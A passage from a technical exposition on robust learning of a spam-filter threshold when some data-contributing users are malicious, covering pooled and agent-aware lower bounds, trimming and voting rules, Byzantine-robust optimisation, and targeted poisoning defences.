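Both proofs can use the two mail filters. A fraction q of messages have score 1, the rest have score 0, and θ* is either 1 or 2.

For the pooled bound, let q = α/(2(1 − α)). On average, the honest agents then hold tb/2 messages with score 1, half as many as the malicious agents can send. By a Chernoff bound, the number of such messages the honest agents hold reaches twice its average with probability below 17/20. So with probability above 3/20, the malicious agents can make the two values of θ* look alike, as in the earlier pooled lower bound.

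In that event, the learner's two possible errors add up to q, so the average error is at least q/2 for at least one cut-off. The error on score 1 is at most q, so for that cut-off it must be at least q/4 with probability at least 1/3. Multiplying 3/20 by 1/3 gives the 1/20 in the theorem, and q/4 is α/(8(1 − α)).

Neither N nor b appears in this bound, so more data does not lower it while the malicious fraction stays fixed. The constant 1/8 is loose. The Kearns–Li limit for fixed filters is eight times as high, or 11% when α is 10%, and the limit for Blanc's randomised filters is four times as high.

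This attack fails against a learner that knows who sent each message. With α = 10% and b = 20, the share of messages with score 1 is 5.6% in the construction. About 68% of honest agents have at least one such message, and all of them label it correctly. The malicious agents can send as many contradictory messages as the honest ones do, but they make up only 10% of the agents, so a vote with one ballot per agent easily gives the right label.

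To defeat such a vote, the malicious agents must match the number of honest agents who have a message with score 1. The second proof therefore makes score 1 rarer, with q = α/(2b), or 0.25% in the same example. The Nb examples then contain t/2 messages with score 1 on average, so with probability above 3/20, at most t agents have such a message.

For each honest agent with a message of score 1, a different malicious agent copies the honest agent's whole dataset and reverses the label on every such message. Any remaining malicious agents send only legitimate messages with score 0. The learner receives pairs of datasets that differ only in the reversed labels. It can tell that one dataset in each pair is a copy, but not which one.

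Konstantinov and colleagues let the learner see an unordered collection of datasets. Account names would not help the learner, since any t of the accounts could be malicious. The rest of the proof is the same as before and gives an error above q/4 = α/(8b).

Because α/b equals t/n, this bound is also t/(8n). Any learner that must reach error ε with δ at most 1/20 therefore needs more than t/(8ε) examples in total. Rearranging the pooled bound in the same way gives more than tb/(8ε) honest examples, so the new lower bound lacks the factor b. This does not prove that a learner can succeed without that factor. The general method of Konstantinov and colleagues, which must also handle noisy labels, does not prove it either, because its guaranteed error shrinks only with √b.

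### One report from each agent

For thresholds with exact labels, a simple rule avoids the factor b. Each agent reports its smallest positive example, or infinity if it has none. The learner sorts the N reports and uses the (t + 1)-th smallest as its cut-off. If that report is infinity, the learner labels everything negative.

The learner for honest agents with different data used the same report as its shared cut-off, c. The value of c is never below θ*, because only the malicious agents can report a number below θ*, and there are at most t of them.

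To see when the cut-off is low enough, let u again be the upper end of the stretch of mass ε just above θ*. If at least t + 1 honest agents have an example in that stretch, at least t + 1 reports are at or below u, so the cut-off is at most u and its error is at most ε. Malicious agents cannot prevent this, because their reports do not change the honest ones.

An honest agent with b examples has at least one in the stretch with probability at least

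p = 1 − (1 − ε)^b.

The probability that the rule fails is therefore at most the probability that t or fewer of the N − t honest agents succeed, when each succeeds independently with probability p. This guarantee is an elementary derivation from the clean-data argument and a binomial calculation, whereas the two lower bounds are published theorems.

Discarding extreme reports is an old idea in distributed computing. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues studied computers that each start with a number, such as a clock time or a sensor reading, and must end up with nearly equal numbers. They proved that if at most t of the values are false, removing the t smallest and the t largest leaves only values within the range of the honest ones. The threshold rule trims only the low end, because a positive example that is too high is uninformative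 but not misleading.

Their synchronous algorithm works only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty, because a faulty computer can send different values to different recipients. The asynchronous version works only if fewer than a fifth are faulty. A mail provider is the only recipient, so this problem doesn't arise, and an honest majority is enough if each honest user sends enough examples.

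### The running example needs 55 honest agents

In the running example, t = 5, b = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. An honest agent has an example in the stretch with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%, and the rule needs six such agents. With 54 honest agents it fails up to 5.5% of the time, and with 55 up to 4.9%. So 55 honest agents, with 1,100 examples in total, are enough. The pooled learner needs about 11,800 honest examples, and the clean case needs 299.

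The rule is close to the best possible here. Suppose the share of messages with score 1 is slightly above ε. The impostor attack then works whenever five or fewer honest agents have a message with score 1, and the learner's two failure probabilities add up to at least the probability that this happens. The learner can keep both at 5% or below only if that probability is at most 10%, which takes 49 honest agents, or 980 examples. Any other agent-aware rule that outputs a fixed filter can therefore need at most six fewer than the 55 agents used here.

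Merging the same 1,100 honest and 100 malicious examples would lose most of their value, because no learner with a fixed filter could then guarantee an error much below 10%.

The general formula follows from the tail bound for the pooled rule, with t in place of tb and p in place of ε. The rule succeeds if there are at least 2(t + ln(1/δ))/p honest agents. When bε is at most 1, p is at least 0.63bε, since 1 − e^(−x) is at least 0.63x for x between 0 and 1. Multiplying the number of agents by b shows that

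(N − t)b ≥ 3.2(t + ln(1/δ))/ε

honest examples are enough. Together with the lower bound of Konstantinov and colleagues and the clean requirement, this gives a sample complexity of order (t + log(1/δ))/ε as long as bε ≤ 1.

The malicious agents must also be a small enough fraction of the total. The expected number of honest agents with an example in the stretch, p(N − t), must exceed t by a margin. In the running example, this is possible with enough agents if fewer than about 15% of them are malicious. The corresponding limit for pooled data is 0.99%.

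The table gives the number of honest examples needed for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The first row shows how each requirement grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Malicious agents t | Examples per agent b | Clean data | Pooled learner | Agent-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | b | log(1/δ)/ε | (tb + log(1/δ))/ε | (t + log(1/δ))/ε, if bε ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 299 | 2,900 | 500 |
| 5 | 1 | 299 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
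| 5 | 20 | 299 | 11,800 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 100 | 299 | 53,800 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 20 | 299 | 105,000 | 6,800 |

When each agent sends one example, the two learners need the same number of examples, because grouping examples by sender doesn't help. The advantage of recording senders grows with b, almost entirely because the pooled learner needs more examples as b increases.

### Volume no longer matters

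A malicious agent who sends a million examples still makes only one report, so the provider doesn't need to cap how many examples each agent sends and can use everything from its most active honest users.

This makes a large difference when users send unequal numbers of examples. In the earlier example with 900 honest users and five malicious accounts, the pooled rule with the best cap guaranteed an error of at most about 0.8%. The report rule needs no cap and can guarantee about 0.016%. An honest user with n_i examples has at least one in the stretch with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(n_i), so heavy users count for more than light ones, but no user can count as more than one agent.

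The number of honest agents needed still depends on how many accounts the attackers open. If each of five attackers opens ten accounts, t is 50 and the provider needs about 340 honest agents instead of 55. In the example with 900 users, attackers could threaten the 1% target with about eight accounts under a pooled cap of 20. Under the report rule they need about 240, because on average that many honest users have an example in the stretch. At the American price of $0.26 per verification, 240 accounts cost only $62, so a small provider is still easy to attack.

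*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that three robust methods for combining clients' updates withstood an adaptive attack by a minority of fake clients. All three failed in tests where fake clients made up 50% or 60% of the total.

The same experiments included FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. When the fake clients all sent identical updates, it gave them no weight, even when they were 60% of the participants. Under an adaptive attack, it reduced the weight of the honest clients instead. With five fake clients, the fake clients' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. Similarity doesn't help against the impostors in the lower bound either, because it is the same in both directions and so can't show which agent is honest and which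 is the impostor.

### Many examples from few agents

Once bε exceeds 1, most honest agents already have an example in the stretch. More examples per agent then help only a little, so the provider needs more agents.

With five malicious agents and 100 examples per agent, p is 63% and 14 honest agents are enough. With 200 examples per agent, nine are enough. The rule always needs at least six honest agents, and if there are only six, each must have an example in the stretch. This takes 475 examples per agent, or 2,850 across the six honest agents. With five honest agents, no number of examples is enough, because the malicious agents can impersonate all of them.

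So if t is fixed, the provider uses the fewest examples by taking a few from each of many agents. But if recruiting agents is expensive, it may prefer to take many examples from each of a few. Eleven agents, five of them malicious, are enough to learn the threshold to within 1% if each honest agent sends 475 examples. A learner that pools the examples would need more than 500 honest agents to withstand the same five malicious agents, however many examples each sent.

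The conclusion changes if the malicious fraction is fixed, so that every group of new agents brings its share of malicious ones. Konstantinov and colleagues stress that recruiting agents cannot then reduce the error to zero, and that b has to grow. For thresholds, the limit follows from the same count of agents. As N grows, the report rule can reach any error above the value of ε at which

1 − (1 − ε)^b = α/(1 − α),

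and no fixed filter can guarantee an error below that value. With 10% malicious agents and 20 examples each, the limit is 0.59%, about nine times the 0.06% in the 2020 theorem. With one example each, it is 11%, the same as for pooled data.

With 20 examples from each user, this provider can still meet a 1% target by recruiting more users, even if the proportion who are malicious stays the same. To meet a 0.1% target, it has to ask each user for at least about 118 examples.

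### If the adversary chooses its agents late

The figures so far are for a fixed-set adversary. A flexible-set adversary can also remove up to t honest agents who have an example in the stretch just above θ*. So the rule still works if at least 2t + 1 of the original N agents had an example there.

In the running example, 11 agents instead of six must have an example in the stretch. This takes 90 agents and 1,800 examples, compared with 60 agents and 1,200 examples for a fixed set. The requirement of 2t + 1 cannot be lowered in the worst case. If 2t or fewer agents have a message with score 1, the adversary can take over about half of them and reverse their labels, so the learner cannot tell the two values of θ* apart.

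Choosing late helps the adversary more here than it did against pooled data, where the provider needed only about a tenth more data. On average, 16 of the 90 agents are useful, and the adversary removes five of them. Still, 1,800 examples are far fewer than the roughly 13,000 a pooled learner needs against the same adversary.

### If t is unknown

The report rule takes t as an input. If the provider guesses four when there are five malicious agents, all five can report the lowest possible score. The fifth-smallest report is then false, and the filter marks all mail as spam. Guessing too high does much less harm, because the cut-off still cannot fall below θ*. With 55 honest agents, a guess of ten raises the guaranteed error from 1% to about 1.7%.

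The same trade-off appears in federated learning. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed methods that average clients' updates while allowing for up to t̂ malicious clients. If t̂ is below the true number t, the result can be arbitrarily bad. With the trimmed mean, for example, false values remain in the average when the server removes too few. If t̂ is at least t, the best possible worst-case error is proportional to t̂/(N − t − t̂), where N is the number of clients and the error is the squared distance from the average of the honest updates, relative to their spread. With 60 clients, five of them malicious, raising t̂ from five to ten increases this factor from 0.10 to 0.22.

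When the corrupted fraction is unknown, one can try many guesses for it. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, used this approach to estimate distributions and their parameters. They run an existing method with a series of guesses and draw a ball around each answer. The ball's radius is the error bound that the method guarantees if the guess is at least the true fraction. The balls for all such guesses contain the truth, so they have a point in common. The estimator finds the smallest guess for which its ball and all the balls for higher guesses have a point in common, and returns such a point. Its error is at most twice the bound that the method would guarantee if given the true fraction, apart from a small loss from trying only some guesses. They also proved that no general procedure of this kind can improve on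 the factor of two.

For thresholds, the learner can skip this procedure and choose the cut-off that fits every example from as many agents as possible, as it did when honest agents had different data. This works if more than t honest agents have an example in the stretch of mass ε on each side of θ*. The proof is the counting argument for minimum disagreement, applied to agents instead of examples.

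In the running example, 61 honest agents are enough for this, or 1,220 examples, about 11% more than the report rule needs.

Like minimum disagreement on pooled data, this method does not use t, the number of malicious agents, but the provider needs an upper limit on t to know what accuracy it has achieved. The data can only give a lower limit. If every cut-off contradicts at least three agents, then at least three agents have sent a false label, but there may be other malicious agents who have so far sent only correct labels.

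Honest mistakes also add to t, because the proofs count any user who sends even one wrong label as a malicious agent. Either rule can fail if enough honest users each send one wrong label. If users mislabel one message in 200, nearly 10% of honest users with 20 examples each will send at least one wrong label. For a provider with 1,000 such users and five malicious ones, this raises t from five to about 100.

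## Recording who sent each example when labels are noisy

Both agent-aware rules for exact labels can fail when labels are noisy, because nearly every honest user may send at least one wrong label. Suppose half of all mail scores below the best cut-off, and honest users mark a tenth of that half as spam anyway. Then 99.4% of honest users who send 100 examples include at least one such label, and both rules fail even if nobody is malicious.

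The provider has to work with shares of examples instead, such as the share that a cut-off gets wrong. With b examples per agent, an honest agent's share varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√b, or five percentage points for 100 examples. A malicious agent can move its share by about that much without standing out. If a fraction α of the agents do this, they shift the average over all agents by order α/√b, whereas they could shift it by order α if the data were pooled.

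### Two coins that look the same

Qiao and Valiant introduced the general problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2018). Their example was a phone keyboard that learns which words people mean by a given typo. Each person supplies too little data to learn from alone, and a few may want to embarrass the company. Pranksters once did something similar to a search engine, making George W. Bush's biography the top result for "miserable failure".

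In one model, each honest agent sends b draws from a distribution over s possible items, and a fraction α of the agents may see the honest data and then send anything. With order (s + b)/α² agents, an algorithm for this model learns the distribution with a total error of order α/√b. If the honest agents' distributions differ from the target by up to η, the error grows by order η. The proof requires α below 1/900.

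The method is easiest to follow for a single probability, such as the chance that a user marks a certain newsletter as spam. The provider counts each agent's "spam" reports and makes a histogram of the counts. Without malicious agents, the histogram would be close to a binomial distribution, and malicious agents can alter at most a fraction α of it. If the probabilities of two binomial distributions differ by a small amount x, the distributions differ by about x√b. So any binomial within order α of the histogram has a probability within order α/√b of the true one.

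Their lower bound uses two slightly biased coins, and it also applies to thresholds. As in the lower bound for clean data, suppose every message has the same score and honest users call it spam with probability either (1 + g)/2 or (1 − g)/2. The wrong filter then has an excess error of g, and each honest agent's data amounts to b tosses of one of the coins. If g = α/√(2b), the two distributions of b tosses differ by at most α. The malicious agents can cancel this difference by sending sequences that are more common under the other coin. The provider then sees the same mixture in both cases, so in one of them it chooses the wrong filter at least half the time, even with infinitely many agents.

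For α = 10% and b = 100, this formula gives an excess error of 0.7%. The true limit is about twice as high. If 10% of agents are malicious, they can hide a difference of up to α/(1 − α), or 11%, between the honest distributions. With 100 tosses, the difference stays below 11% until g reaches about 1.4%.

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved a lower bound for noisy labels in 2020. Its adversarial term is only of order α/b, and it requires a VC dimension of at least 2, so the two-coin argument gives a stronger result for thresholds.

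### One vote for each agent

A simple vote reaches the limit in the one-score problem. Each agent votes for the label that is more common among its own examples, abstaining if there is a tie, and the provider follows the majority. When g is small, the honest votes for the better filter outnumber those for the worse one by about 0.8g√b times the number of honest agents. With enough agents, the vote therefore comes out right whenever this lead exceeds t, that is, when

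g > 1.25 · α/((1 − α)√b).

With pooled data, the better filter leads by (N − t)bg on average over the honest examples, and the malicious agents can reduce that lead by up to tb with false reports. The pooled learner therefore needs g > α/(1 − α), a threshold that is eight times as large when b = 100.

The table shows the smallest g at which each method chooses correctly with probability 95%, for 1,000 agents with 100 examples each.

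| Malicious agents | Pooled majority | One vote per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.78% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 2.1% |

Voting loses a little accuracy when every agent is honest, because an agent with 51 "spam" reports counts the same as one with 70. With ten malicious agents, voting already halves the error.

The same vote works for any number of scores. Two cut-offs disagree only about messages with scores between them, and the label of each such example agrees with one of the two. If θ* is now the best cut-off, the label of an honest example between θ* and another cut-off θ agrees with θ* with probability at least one half. The majority of any number of these labels is therefore at least as likely to agree with θ* as with θ. The provider can have the agents vote on every pair of cut-offs and choose the cut-off whose largest losing margin is smallest.

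Apart from chance, θ* loses no contest by more than t votes, because only malicious agents vote against it on balance. The chosen cut-off's worst defeat is no bigger than that of θ*, so it loses to θ* by at most t votes. Up to t of its votes may come from malicious agents, so θ* leads by at most 2t votes among honest agents. With enough agents, the excess error is then at most about twice the limit from the two coins, or 2.8% for α = 10% and b = 100. Whole-number scores from 0 to 1,000 give about 500,000 pairs of cut-offs, which a computer can check quickly. This is an elementary argument for thresholds rather than a published theorem, and the method does not need t as an input.

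### Removing suspicious agents

The published methods were designed for much richer problems. Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm estimates the probability of every possible subset of the items. A message with a whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 and a label can take 2,002 forms, so there are about 10^603 subsets. Their second algorithm avoids this, but its running time grows exponentially with b.

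*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) describes two faster algorithms from 2019. The one by Sitan Chen, Jerry Li and Ankur Moitra was much faster, though still slower than polynomial time at the best accuracy. Jain and Orlitsky's runs in polynomial time and uses order s/ε² examples to reach an error of ε, the same as with clean data. Both had errors of order α√(log(1/α)/b), slightly above the limit. Both also needed more examples as the number of items grew, so neither worked for scores that can be any real number.

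The 2020 paper removed this dependence by estimating only the subsets that matter for the task. A threshold's error rate is the share of examples marked "not spam" at or above the cut-off plus the share marked "spam" below it. If the provider knows each share to within τ, the cut-off with the lowest estimated error has an excess error of at most 4τ, as in the argument for clean data. Counting both labels on each side, 1,002 cut-offs give only about 4,000 subsets to check.

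For each of these subsets, their cleaning procedure works as follows:

1. Calculate the share of each agent's examples that fall in the subset, and take the median over all agents.
2. Give each agent a corruption score. It is zero if the agent's share is within 3√(ln(6e/α)/b) of the median, and otherwise it is the square of the distance.
3. If the scores add up to more than 25αN ln(6e/α)/b, remove agents one at a time, choosing each at random with probability proportional to its score. Stop once the total falls below four-fifths of that level.

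The provider then merges the remaining agents' data and picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 agents with 10,000 examples each, and 100 of the agents are malicious. About 20% of an honest agent's examples fall in some subset, but 50% of each malicious agent's examples do. This raises the average by three percentage points. The margin in step 2 is 6.8 points, so honest agents score zero, while each malicious agent scores 0.3², or 0.09. The malicious agents' total of 9 is above the trigger of about 1.27, so the procedure removes 89 of them before it stops. The remaining 11 raise the average by less than 0.4 points.

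The malicious agents would do better to stay just inside the margin, where all their scores are zero. They could then move the average by nearly 0.7 points. In general, the procedure leaves an error proportional to α times the margin, which gives the bound of order α√(log(1/α)/b).

The random choice in step 3 protects honest agents who score high by chance. While the total is above the stopping level, each agent removed is malicious with probability at least 95%. The procedure therefore removes few honest agents, even after it has gone through every subset.

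For a class of VC dimension d, Jain and Orlitsky proved that cleaning followed by minimum disagreement has an excess error of order

α√(log(1/α)/b)

when there are at least order (d log(b/α) + log(1/δ))/α² agents. The fraction α can be as high as 40%, but the learner must know an upper limit on it.

The general theorem does not come with a fast algorithm, because some classes have too many subsets to search. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast algorithm for classifiers whose positive region is a union of at most k intervals. This includes thresholds, whose positive region is one interval. The algorithm cuts the line into pieces that contain equal numbers of examples, treats each piece as a single item and applies the 2019 method. It needs √b/α times as many agents, which is 100 times as many when b = 100 and α = 10%. A threshold learner can avoid this increase, because n examples give only n +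 1 distinguishable cut-offs, so a computer can run the general procedure on all the relevant subsets in polynomial time.

### A filter that does not need to know α

In the same year, Konstantinov and colleagues instead compared agents with each other. They measured the distance between two agents' datasets as the largest difference between any one classifier's error rates on the two. For thresholds, the provider calculates the error rate on both datasets at every cut-off and records the largest gap. It keeps every agent that is close to at least half of the others, then applies minimum disagreement to the kept agents' data.

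Suppose every honest agent's observed error rates are within s of the true ones, for all cut-offs at once. Two agents count as close if their distance is at most 2s. Honest agents are all close to one another and form a majority, so the filter keeps them all. A malicious agent that passes the filter must be close to at least one honest agent, so its error rates are within 2s of that agent's and within 3s of the true ones. Together, the remaining malicious agents can shift the average error rate of any cut-off by at most 3αs, and the difference between two cut-offs' averages by at most 6αs.

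Since s is of order 1/√b, the excess error is at most of order

1/√((N − t)b) + α/√b,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the clean rate for the honest data. The filter never uses α, and if nobody is malicious the second term disappears, so a provider that runs it as a precaution gives up nothing in the rate.

Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to 1,000 agents with 100 examples each gives s = 48 percentage points at δ = 0.05. Two agents then count as close even if their error rates differ by 95 points, so the filter removes almost no agents. It guarantees an excess error of at most 4.7% with ten malicious agents and 30% with a hundred, whereas minimum disagreement on the pooled data guarantees at most 2.9% and 13%. The filter's guarantee becomes the better one somewhere between 650 and 800 examples per agent. With 10,000 examples per agent and a hundred malicious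 agents, the filter guarantees about 3%, while no pooled learner with a fixed filter can guarantee less than 11%.

Jain and Orlitsky's margin is just as wide when b is small, and it is 68 points for 100 examples and α = 10%. A provider with 100 examples per user would have to either set narrower margins than the proofs allow or use the vote.

Against a flexible-set adversary, the proven rate for the filter is worse: α is replaced by its fourth root, which for α = 1% is 0.32 instead of 0.01. Konstantinov and colleagues believe this comes from their method of proof, and a rough calculation supports them. If an adversary removes the tenth of honest agents with the lowest error rates for some cut-off, the average of the rest rises by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, or one percentage point when b = 100, which is close to α/√b.

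### About √N malicious agents cost little

If few of the agents are malicious, N − t is close to N, and the total n is Nb. The rate is then roughly

(1 + t/√N)/√n.

Without malicious agents, the error falls at the rate 1/√n, so t malicious agents multiply it by about 1 + t/√N. Up to about √N of them increase the error by only a constant factor.

With 1,000 agents, √N is about 32. If b = 100, the clean rate is 0.32%. Ten malicious agents raise the rate to 0.42%, and a hundred raise it to 1.3%, about four times the clean rate. These figures leave out constants, but the vote's error in the one-score problem grows similarly, by a factor of 1.2 with ten malicious agents and 3.2 with a hundred. The pooled floor, α/(1 − α), is 1.0% with ten malicious agents and 11% with a hundred.

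In pooled data, the damage from malicious agents matches the clean rate when t is only √(N/b), or about three agents in this example.

Jain and Orlitsky's theorem also involves √N, because its condition that N be at least of order 1/α² means that t is at least about √N, ignoring logarithms. If there are fewer malicious agents, one can still run the method as if there were √N of them. The error is then of order 1/√(Nb), the clean rate, again ignoring logarithms.

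As the number of agents N grows, √N becomes a smaller fraction of them. A provider with a million users can tolerate about 1,000 malicious ones with almost no effect on the error, but that is only 0.1% of its users, whereas a provider with 1,000 users can tolerate about 3%. If the malicious fraction stays fixed while the provider recruits more users, t eventually exceeds √N, and the error stops falling once it reaches order α/√b.

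Setting the rate equal to ε and solving for n gives the number of examples needed. Since α/√b equals t√b/n, the malicious agents add a term of order t√b/ε to the number needed without them. The table leaves out constants and logarithms of N and b. It assumes that most agents are honest and, for the agent-aware learner, that b is at most 1/ε with exact labels and at most 1/ε² with noisy labels.

| | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
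|---|---|---|
| Clean data | log(1/δ)/ε | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Pooled learner | (tb + log(1/δ))/ε | tb/ε + log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Agent-aware learner | (t + log(1/δ))/ε | t√b/ε + log(1/δ)/ε² |

Recording the senders removes the factor b when labels are exact, but only reduces it to √b when labels are noisy, because chance differences between honest agents can conceal malicious ones.

Noise also makes the attack account for a smaller share of the examples needed. In the running example, with five malicious agents, a cap of 20 and ε = 0.01, the malicious term is about 10,000 examples for a pooled learner and 2,200 for an agent-aware one. The provider would need at least 27,000 examples even if every agent were honest, so recording the senders saves a modest share of the total. With a hundred malicious agents and a cap of 100, the malicious term is a million examples for the pooled learner and 100,000 for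 the agent-aware one, so recording the senders saves most of the data.

### Is it worth sharing data at all?

Konstantinov and colleagues concluded that honest agents gain by sharing their data even when some participants are malicious. An agent that learns alone has an error of order 1/√b, and sharing replaces most of this with α/√b. In the one-score problem, a user with 100 examples who learns alone can reliably detect g only if it is at least about 16%, compared with 2.1% when 1,000 users vote and 100 of them are malicious.

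*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It studies agents who train models by exchanging updates, without a central learner. In its bounds, malicious agents add an error that does not vanish however much data the honest agents have. The paper therefore recommends cooperation when honest agents have little data and their data differ a lot, and describes it as unnecessary when their data all come from the same distribution.

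The two conclusions rest on upper bounds for different methods. The guarantee for that training method leaves an error that never vanishes, but a central learner can avoid it because α/√b goes to zero as b grows. The 2020 advice is therefore the one that applies to a mail provider that receives everyone's examples.

### Byzantine optimisation

Engineers who train models on many machines face a similar problem when some machines send false results. They call such machines Byzantine. In each round, every machine calculates from its own data how the model's parameters should change, and a server combines these gradients. In 2018, Dong Yin and colleagues and Dan Alistarh and colleagues designed training methods that withstand Byzantine machines. Konstantinov and colleagues report the error of these methods as

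1/√((N − t)b) + α/√b + 1/b,

again up to logarithms. The first two terms match the filter's rate. Both groups also proved lower bounds with an α/√b term, for estimating averages and for optimisation.

The extra 1/b matters when few agents are malicious. With b = 100 it is 1%, more than the other two terms together when t = 10. Medians have this kind of error even without an attack. If 0.3% of messages fall in some subset and each agent has 100 examples, about three-quarters of the agents have none there, so the median share is zero and the estimate is off by 0.3 percentage points. Yin and colleagues could remove the term if they knew an upper limit on α. Jain and Orlitsky avoid the problem by using the median only to spot outliers and then averaging the remaining agents. In the pairwise vote, agents with no examples between the two cut-offs abstain.

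These optimisation methods also assume that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, and often that it is convex. The number of mistakes a threshold makes jumps as the cut-off passes each example and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. A provider would have to train on a smooth substitute, such as logistic loss, and the guarantees would apply to that substitute rather than to the number of mistakes.

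### More parameters, and honest agents who differ

A threshold is unusually easy to defend against malicious data because it has only one parameter. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression with D parameters, trained on H honest examples and P malicious ones using either of two standard robust ways of combining gradients. If D is large and at least 169H²/P², and there are enough honest examples, the attacker can make any model it chooses a point where training stops. In many dimensions, each honest example points almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, while the attacker can aim all its examples the same way. Honest examples cannot scatter like this on a line, which has only two directions.

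Hoang also considered combining one gradient from each source instead of one from each example. An attacker's influence then depends on the fraction of sources it controls, not on how much data it sends. Each honest gradient is also more informative because it averages many examples. He conjectured that the attack then requires the number of parameters, D, to be at least of order bH²/P², where H and P are the numbers of honest and malicious sources and b is the number of examples from each. With 900 honest sources, 100 malicious ones and 100 examples from each, this threshold would rise from order 81 to order 8,100. Hoang's argument is informal, and he left the proof open.

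Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, found that several popular defences also get worse as D grows. When these defences estimate an average with D coordinates, the error due to malicious agents can reach order α√(D/b), although the best possible is α/√b. The 2020 filter is one of these defences when D is at least the number of agents. Malicious agents can spread their changes over many coordinates so that each one's distance from the honest agents looks normal, even though they all push the average the same way. This loss does not arise for thresholds, because √D is 1.

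Their own method looks for the direction in which the agents' gradients vary more than chance would explain. It then removes agents at random, with those furthest out in that direction most likely to go, much as Jain and Orlitsky's procedure does for a single subset. The paper also allows honest agents to differ. If h measures the typical difference between an agent and the average over all agents, the best possible error for the common parameters is of order

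√(D/(Nb)) + α/√b + √α · h,

and the method achieves this over a wide range of settings, up to logarithms. Like the Byzantine methods, it needs a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to counting a threshold's mistakes.

The last term does not shrink as agents send more examples. It is a tenth of h when 1% of agents are malicious and about a third of h when 10% are. Malicious agents can hide in large differences among honest agents, as well as in chance variation.

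Honest accounts may also contain some bad examples, for instance if a hijacker uses each account for only a few votes. *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) mentions recent work on estimating averages when some batches are wholly malicious and the others may contain some bad examples. For thresholds, bad examples in honest accounts bring back part of the error floor for pooled data. If 1% of every account's examples are malicious, all the accounts look alike, and no fixed filter can guarantee an excess error below about 1%, however many examples each account sends.

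## Attacks on a chosen test point and correctly labelled poison, 2020 to 2026

Every attack so far has aimed to raise the filter's average error, but a spammer may care about only one message. If the malicious agents see the honest examples and the next test message before they send anything, they can tailor their examples to that message. The provider has to limit the share of new mail on which such an attack would succeed. That share is at least as large as the error from any one set of malicious examples, and it could be much larger.

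Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, worked out when learning is still possible under this attack with exact labels. If the number of bad examples grows more slowly than the sample, any class learnable from clean data remains learnable. If the bad examples make up a fixed share of the sample, the expected error can approach 1 for some classes. A cap on each agent's examples ensures that the first condition holds, because tb stays the same as n grows.

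Their simplest defence is to train on a random subsample so small that it probably contains no bad examples. This works only if the adversary doesn't know which examples the learner will draw. In the running example, with 100 bad examples, their formula gives a subsample of 369 from a pool of 13.6 million. A pool of about 1.5 million would be enough for the proof, because the chance of drawing a bad example would then be at most 2.5%. Both pools are far larger than the 11,800 honest examples that the skipping rule needed against an ordinary attack.

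### Exact labels leave only one place to attack

The skipping rule needs no more than 11,800 against the targeted attack either, because malicious agents harm it most by sending nothing. Any other attack gives a lower cut-off that is still at or above θ*, so the filter misfiles only messages that it would also have misfiled if those agents had sent nothing. Even taken together, the other attacks therefore add no misfiled messages to those misfiled under silence, so knowing the test message doesn't help the malicious agents. The same argument applies to the rule that uses the (t + 1)-th smallest report and its figure of 55 honest agents.

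Under minimum disagreement, a malicious group can push the learned cut-off up to misclassify a message just above θ*, or down to misclassify one just below it. Messages on both sides count towards the share of mail at risk, so keeping that share to 1% takes about 22,600 honest examples instead of 12,150.

For richer classes, knowing the test point can help the adversary a great deal. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that with exact labels the best achievable error is of order dη once n is at least 1/η, where d is the VC dimension. Their adversary may replace examples of its choice, as in nasty noise, but the limit for an ordinary attack under nasty noise was 2η for any d.

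An example shows where the extra factor of d comes from. Suppose a filter must learn separate labels for ten kinds of message, each making up 1% of the mail, and the adversary can change 0.5% of the examples. That is enough to reverse half the labels on one kind, which makes the correct label impossible to determine for 1% of the mail. An adversary who sees the test message first can do this to whichever kind it belongs to, so 10% of the mail is at risk. For thresholds, every doubtful message lies next to θ*, so seeing the test message first does not give the adversary other places to attack.

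With d = 1 and η = tb/n, the bound is of order tb/n. The provider needs order tb/ε examples to reach error ε, the same rate as for pooled data without targeting.

### Voting over parts of the data

These general results use a simple, earlier method from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. An inserted or deleted example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning label leads by 13 votes, six such changes cannot overturn it. The learner can state this margin for every prediction, whatever the attack.

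A hash of each example's content decides which part it joins, so a bad example cannot move other examples into different parts. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half of their test predictions against more than 500 inserted or deleted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they guaranteed at least half against nine.

For thresholds, each part can use the smallest-positive rule, and the majority vote then gives the middle cut-off. With 100 bad examples scattered over the parts, about 325 parts and 47,500 honest examples are enough in the running example. The vote needs four times as many examples as the skipping rule because it protects against cut-offs that are too low as well as too high, even though parts without bad examples never set the cut-off too low.

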